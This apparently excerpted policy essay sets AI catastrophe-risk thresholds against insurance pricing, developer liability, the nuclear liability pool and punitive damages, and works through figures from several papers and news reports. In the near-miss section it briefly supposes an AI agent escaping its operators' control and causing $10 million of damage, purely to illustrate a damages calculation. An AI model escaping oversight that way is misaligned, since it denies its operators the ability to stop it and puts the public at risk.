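Adding up deaths and dollars is an ethical choice. Some industries adjust this approach for fairness. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. Whether people consented to a risk can also matter. Drivers accept the risks of driving to get somewhere, but many of the people an AI-assisted epidemic would kill never chose to use the model.

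*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, counts severe damage to human rights, equality and social norms as potentially intolerable, alongside deaths and economic losses. Its eight categories include discrimination and socioeconomic disruption, which California's definition of catastrophe would not cover. These harms are real, but including them makes a single limit harder to set, because there is no agreed way to compare large-scale discrimination with a number of deaths.

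The Berkeley researchers recommend comparing each model with a suitable baseline, leaving a margin for error and agreeing on limits with a wide range of people, but they don't set final limits themselves. They argue that waiting for better estimates could mean acting only after a disaster, so they favor "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety.

### How much risk growth could justify

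In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society chooses how long to use AI and keeps the gains after it stops.

Let *g* be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk and *v* the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. Another year of AI raises consumption by a fraction *g*, but it also brings a chance δ of losing everything, which is worth *v*. Society should therefore continue as long as *g* is greater than δ × *v*, and stop when

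v = g / δ.

Jones assumes that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today (*v* = 6). With his figures, *g*/δ is 10, so society should use AI until *v* reaches 10. *v* rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from each extra dollar. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same benefit, and if γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

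| γ | Years of AI before stopping | Consumption at that point | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

The acceptable risk ranges from one in three to one in fifty because of a disagreement about how much people enjoy getting richer. It is just as sensitive to the yearly risk, δ. If δ is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/δ is 5, which is less than 6, so society should never start. Jones also finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI would help them live longer, since they would be trading one chance of death against another.

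Even 2% is an enormous risk by any safety regulator's standards. Jones's model treats extinction mainly as a loss to people alive today, and anyone who also values future generations would accept less risk. The model also assumes that one decision maker acts for everyone and that everyone shares in the growth. A company that releases an AI model keeps part of the gain and bears only a small part of the risk, so it can't use the calculation to justify its own decision.

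The results also apply to AI as a whole. Suppose society accepted the 4% in the middle row, and thirteen developers each made four releases a year for 4.5 years. If the risk were split evenly, each release could add less than 0.02 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and somebody would have to enforce that limit.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones calculates that, at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. Very large spending on safety could therefore be worthwhile if it reduces the risk.

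### Who should decide

Developers know the most about their models, but a limit on risk gives them a reason to underestimate that risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit set in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. The company can still skew its risk estimate, because estimates are uncertain enough for it to get the answer it wants with "an added veneer of plausibility".

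A company can greatly understate a risk without telling an obvious lie. Suppose it estimates the risk of a biological attack by multiplying the probabilities of five steps, from having the idea to releasing the agent. If it lowers each probability by a fifth, the estimate falls by two thirds (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), yet no single figure would look wrong to a reviewer.

Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to a different assessor, some of them from outside the company. An assessor who sees only one step doesn't know how far the total is from the limit, so has less idea which answer would be convenient. This wouldn't help if all the assessors hoped for more work from the same company. Regulators may need to check the estimates or make their own.

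*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies must not be the only ones to decide what is "safe enough", because the risks fall on everyone. Food and drug makers, by comparison, don't have the final word on the safety of their own products. The paper calls for governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds as well as test whether models meet them. It doesn't count industry bodies as independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all of their funding.

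Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limit. Elected governments already decide how much risk the public should bear from reactors and aircraft, and the US nuclear regulator consulted the public about its safety goals. Governments also have intelligence about would-be attackers that companies lack. A good risk estimate needs to combine this intelligence with companies' better knowledge of how people use their models.

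A legitimate regulator may still lack the ability to do the job. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter warned that the AI Office was short of staff and said its safety unit should grow to 100 people. They also found that nobody there was responsible for anticipating developments in AI. Such an office would struggle to challenge a developer's risk estimate, let alone produce its own in the few weeks before a release.

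The other objection is that any number would be premature. If estimates can be wrong by a factor of 100, whoever chose the assumptions would decide whether a release met a legal limit of 0.01 percentage points. Companies might also put their effort into defending the number instead of reducing the risk. But without a number, someone still has to choose how much risk to accept, because every release carries some. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) makes the related point that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much they will accept.

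False precision is a strong argument against a rule that bases a yes-or-no decision on a single estimate, but a weaker one against requiring developers to state a range. The EU code already allows numerical ranges, and its signatories' taskforce, which the European Commission says is chaired by the AI Office, could agree on a common scale for them.

Koessler and colleagues also suggest that crossing a limit could trigger something milder than a ban, such as further tests or a report to the regulator. A rule could apply this idea to estimated ranges. If only the top of the range is above the limit, the developer would have to notify the regulator and explain what would narrow the range. If the whole range is above the limit, the developer couldn't release the model. The hypothetical release would go to the regulator for review because its estimated range extends to both sides of its limit.

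## Insurance: pricing AI catastrophe without claims data

An insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk, so its prices may be more reliable than a developer's own risk ratings. If insurers sold cover against AI catastrophes, a developer's premium might show how much risk a release carries, and a safer release would cost less to insure. But premiums cover more than expected claims, which can be the smallest part of the premium for a rare catastrophe.

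### How insurers build a premium

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by researchers, insurers and staff of AI companies, give a formula that simplifies to

premium = severity × probability × exposure × adjustments / (1 − profit margin).

The first three terms give the expected loss. The adjustments account for the AI system's design, the industry that uses it and the chance that one fault will produce claims from many customers at once. If a shop's AI agent has a 1% chance a year of causing a $1 million loss, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. If the adjustments add 50% and the insurer wants a 20% margin, the premium is $10,000 × 1.5 / 0.8 = $18,750.

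An insurer with thousands of such customers can pay most years' claims out of that year's premiums. It can't do that for a catastrophe, so it also needs capital, which is investors' money held for very bad years. Investors want a return for risking their money, and the customer pays for that return.

Suppose a release adds a 0.02% yearly chance of a $100 billion loss, and investors want 8% a year on their capital. The expected loss is only $20 million a year. The rest of the premium depends mainly on how much capital the insurer sets aside.

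European insurance rules base the capital an insurer must hold on the *99.5% value at risk*, the loss it would exceed in only one year in 200. If an AI disaster happens once in 5,000 years on average, then 4,999 of 5,000 typical years have no loss from it. When those years are ranked from smallest loss to largest, the 99.5% mark falls at year 4,975, so the value at risk is zero, even if the disaster would cause a $100 trillion loss.

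*Tail value at risk* does register the disaster, because it is the average loss in the years beyond the mark. The worst 25 years include one with a $100 billion loss and 24 with none, so the average is $4 billion. In general, for a single possible loss *L* with a probability *p* no greater than 1 − α, where α is the chosen level (here 0.995),

tail value at risk = p × L / (1 − α).

Raising the confidence level of the ordinary value at risk also works, but the result jumps from zero at any level below 99.98% to $100 billion at any level above it. An exceedance curve shows the same loss, and nobody has to choose a level.

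The next table gives the premium under three rules for capital, leaving out expenses and profit. The last column shows what happens if the true probability is ten times higher.

| Capital set aside | Premium at 0.02% | Premium at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% value at risk (zero in both cases) | $20 million | $200 million |
| Tail value at risk ($4 billion, then $40 billion) | $340 million | $3.4 billion |
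| The whole loss ($100 billion) | $8.02 billion | $8.2 billion |

The same risk costs $20 million or $8 billion to insure, depending on the pricing rule. If the true probability is ten times the insurer's estimate, the correct premium is ten times higher under the first two rules but only 2% higher under the third. An observer could therefore infer from an $8 billion premium what investors charge for $100 billion of capital, but almost nothing about the chance of a disaster.

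The prices of the cheaper policies are better evidence of the probability of a catastrophe, but the insurer may not be able to pay the claims. With $4 billion set aside, it could pay 4% of a $100 billion claim. Large insurers address this problem by using the same capital to back policies against hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan, which rarely strike in the same year. An AI catastrophe is harder to combine with other risks because it could also crash the stock market and shrink the insurer's own investments.

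Uncertainty about the probability also raises the price. If an insurer thinks 0.002%, 0.02% and 0.2% are equally likely to be the true probability, the average is 0.074% and the expected loss is $74 million, nearly four times the expected loss at the middle estimate. Competition lowers the price. If three insurers each believed one of those figures, the developer would buy from the one with the lowest estimate, whose expected loss is only $2 million. The market price would then reflect the estimate of the most optimistic insurer, who is also the most likely to go bankrupt.

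### Working without claims

Trout and colleagues suggest substitutes for each missing number. Insurers can estimate the cost of an incident from similar incidents that didn't involve AI. For example, a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text can create much the same legal liability as an employee who does. Deliberate attacks on the system can show how bad a failure might get, and tests under normal conditions can show how often it fails. The AI developer's usage records can replace company revenue as the measure of exposure. Insurers can then give discounts for better safeguards, as nuclear insurers do when they vary premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections.

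They would keep relying on tests even after claims arrive, because claims involving last year's agents may not reflect the risks of this year's. That seems right for an agent that deletes files or gives bad refunds. Tests help much less with a $100 billion loss, because a failure rate in a test doesn't show how many failures lead to a disaster. Trout and colleagues also expect that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse, which includes the biological and cyber attacks that developers worry about most.

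Insurers use scenario models for catastrophes. They imagine an event, such as a fault in one widely used AI model, and add up the claims from every customer it would affect. If the fault cost 10,000 customers $1 million each, the total would be $10 billion. This is a realistic worry because three companies supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from a single company. They can't price a failure in one model that produces thousands of claims at once.

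A scenario gives the size of the claims but not their probability, so it is more useful for deciding how much cover to sell than what to charge. Insurers can exclude the scenario from their policies, set a low limit on what they will pay, or pool the risk with other insurers.

Exclusions and low limits protect the insurer from a catastrophe, but they also remove most or all of its cost from the premium. Under a policy that pays at most $50 million, the hypothetical disaster adds 0.02% × $50 million = $10,000 a year to expected claims, whether it costs $100 billion or $1 trillion. The premium would depend almost entirely on smaller, more common failures.

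### Exclusions and small policies

Insurers have mostly chosen those two protections for AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims, according to Futurism's *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI*. WR Berkley wanted to exclude claims from "any actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG said it had no plans to apply its exclusions yet.

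Two months later, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026. That count overstates how much coverage insurers have withdrawn, because filing an exclusion only allows an insurer to use it, and AIG says it adopts the standard forms automatically.

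*AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by Hindustan Times, cites Aon's estimate that more than 90% of insured AI risk is still "silent", meaning it falls under ordinary business policies that neither include nor exclude AI. Nobody has therefore priced it separately. Marsh, the largest broker, told insurers in a letter that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and would cause more disputes over claims.

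Some insurers sell AI policies. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. But Bloomberg Law describes policies that cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems the customer can't explain, which could rule out any large language model. Leading cyber insurers now state that they cover security failures caused by AI, but a $5 million cyber policy might pay only $500,000 of an AI claim, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026).

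AI developers have little insurance compared with what they might owe. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself. Anthropic was already using its own funds towards a $1.5 billion legal settlement.

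Insurers who specialise in AI told the *Journal* that the biggest developers may be accumulating liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. They would profit if developers believed this, so the figure deserves some suspicion. But cover is in short supply. George Lewin-Smith, who runs one of these insurers, said that the developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if it existed.

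### What Anthropic told its investors

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, American law required it to tell buyers about the risks. These took up 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also admitted that deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is a judgement call it may get wrong, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports.

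National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. Anthropic added that it might face large uninsured losses.

None of these accounts includes a probability. A prospectus is also about harm to the business, which can be very different from harm to the public. Anthropic warned, for example, that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. Companies commonly list every danger they can think of, partly because they could be sued for an omission, so the number of pages is weak evidence of how worried Anthropic is. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz thinks the company played down the danger and mentioned existential risk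 only briefly.

Anthropic's share price is a poor measure of catastrophe risk, even if buyers take that risk into account. The IPO valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). A 0.02% yearly chance of a disaster that makes the shares worthless would cost shareholders an expected $300 million a year, or 0.02% of the company's value. The shares rose 17% on their first day, so nobody could detect an effect that small. Shareholders also can't lose more than they invested, however many people the disaster harms.

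Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. The risk of extinction therefore doesn't affect their relative price. The price of an insurance policy against extinction wouldn't reflect that risk either, because nobody would be left to claim.

### Losses larger than the company

An insurer pays what its customer legally owes. Weil and Arnold (2025) therefore argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't make developers bear the cost of harm unless the law makes them liable for it. Even a developer that is liable for all the harm it causes can pay only what it has.

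Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The share sale and a private placement raised about $107 billion more, a little of which went to its founders. But it had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with almost $70 billion due within a year. It might survive a $100 billion claim. At $10 million per life, however, a disaster that killed 100,000 people would be a loss of $1 trillion. If a developer could pay $200 billion before going bankrupt, it would bear a fifth of that loss, and victims or taxpayers would bear the rest.

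*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance before they train or deploy advanced models. The required amount would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's summary, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. A developer that couldn't get cover would be unable to release the model, which would give insurers influence over the decision.

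Insurance can also make a company less careful, because somebody else pays for its accidents. This effect is called *moral hazard*. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers' inspections and conditions outweigh it. He finds that these have the most potential to help with catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, because market pressure does little to prevent those. He recommends requiring only a few large developers to buy insurance, and only for catastrophic risks, preferably from a shared insurer that they own, called a *mutual*. Each member would then pay for the others' disasters, so it would have a reason to check on them. He would ban a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, since the developer would in effect be promising to pay itself.

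The evidence that insurers reduce harm is mixed. Trout and colleagues cite a German survey in which cyber losses among insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, while those across the economy rose by 250%. But companies that buy cyber insurance may be more careful to begin with, and some researchers doubt that cyber insurers improve security much. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund his 2025 study.

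### The nuclear liability pool

The main precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on compensation for reactor accidents. Congress was preparing the law when it asked for the 1957 estimate. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that AI developers should have similar liability. It would be *strict*, so a developer would owe compensation even if it had been careful. It would also be *exclusive*, so victims would claim against one company instead of suing everyone involved, and *limited* to a maximum amount.

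Trout and colleagues describe three layers of payment under the nuclear scheme. If the $100 billion loss occurred under a scheme of the same size, the layers would pay as follows.

| Who pays | Most they would pay | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | About $0.5 billion | 0.5% |
| The industry together | About $13 billion | 13% |
| The government | The remaining $86.5 billion | 86.5% |

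The act gave private insurers enough confidence to enter the market, and utilities could then afford to build reactors. But copying it for AI would leave taxpayers with most of the cost of a catastrophe. Making both private layers ten times as large would cover the $100 billion loss but only 13.5% of a $1 trillion one. The first layer would then need $5 billion from insurers, who currently sell AI policies of up to $50 million.

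A pool also needs members who can still pay after one of them has a disaster. After an accident at one reactor, the owners of the others can still sell electricity. AI developers are fewer and might suffer the same failure at the same time. Even if only one failed, the others' share prices could collapse just when they had to pay.

A government that promises to pay the top layer of losses also makes developers less careful, unless it charges for the promise or sets conditions. Governments can hardly avoid making some such promise, because they usually help after a disaster even if they never agreed to. Trout and colleagues argue for a formal agreement partly because the government could demand premiums or better security in return.

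*Catastrophe bonds* would bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors put, say, $1 billion into a trust and receive interest well above the normal rate. If the specified disaster happens, the trust pays their money to the insurer, and otherwise they get it back. A small risk would be hard to infer from the price of such bonds, although some researchers hope the price would reveal what investors know about AI risk. The trust holds the whole loss in advance, as in the last row of the premium table. If investors demand 5 percentage points of extra interest, a 0.02% chance of disaster accounts for only 0.02 of those points, so a tenfold error in that estimate would be hard to see in the price. Trout and colleagues add that investors know much less about the models than developers do, so somebody would still have to assess the risk before the bond was sold. In the cyber insurance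 market, these bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover.

### Charging for near misses

In *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, published in Noema, Weil argues that ordinary liability stops working when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. He proposes collecting the money beforehand, by having courts award punitive damages (damages beyond the harm done) after smaller accidents that could have become such a disaster.

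For example, suppose an AI agent escapes its operators' control and does $10 million of damage before someone stops it. Suppose also that there is one $1 trillion catastrophe for every 1,000 accidents like this, and that the developer could pay only $200 billion of it. The unpaid $800 billion, spread over 1,000 accidents, comes to $800 million per accident. A court would therefore charge the developer $810 million, which is the $10 million of damage plus that $800 million.

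This would make the developer bear the full expected harm, but the court has to estimate how often such accidents turn into catastrophes. The punitive part should be $80 million if the probability is one in 10,000 and $8 billion if it is one in 100. A tenfold error in the probability changes that amount tenfold, as it did for two of the three premiums. Reactor regulators use the same reasoning when they count a near miss as a fraction of a meltdown, but they have failure records for pumps and valves.

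The law is another obstacle. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a post by Weil, explains that American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and have never based them on harm that didn't happen. Developers might also prevent the small accidents that trigger the damages without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Weil concedes this in a discussion of the post, and would set the highest damages for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. In a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil also accepts that courts would have nothing to award these damages for if no small accidents came before a catastrophe.

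Weil wants to expand punitive damages, but Trout and colleagues note that limiting them would make liability easier to insure.

### Proving that the model caused the harm

All of these proposals except the bonds depend on showing that a particular developer's model caused the harm. Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove carelessness, but they still have to prove causation, usually by showing that the model more likely than not caused the harm.

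Suppose the yearly chance of the $100 billion disaster is 0.32%, of which the release added 0.02 percentage points. The release then causes one in 16 such disasters, as in the earlier example. How much the developer should expect to pay depends heavily on the rule a court applies.

| Rule | Payment after a disaster | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Victims must show causation is more likely than not | Nothing | $0 |
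| Pay in full if the attacker used the model | $100 billion | Up to $320 million |
| Pay in proportion to the risk added | $6.25 billion | $20 million |

(The middle figure assumes that every attacker would use the new model.)

Only the proportional rule charges the developer for exactly the risk it added. It also makes bankruptcy less likely, because the developer pays a sixteenth of the loss each time. But to apply it, the court needs to know both the baseline risk and the increase, and the developer has a strong incentive to understate the increase. Charging developers too much can also hurt the public. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) warns that strict liability could raise insurance costs enough to harm the people it is supposed to protect.

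Better records would settle some cases. A developer's logs can show that an attacker used its model and how the model responded, but not whether an older model would have been enough. The developer of an open-weight model has no logs from copies that other people run.
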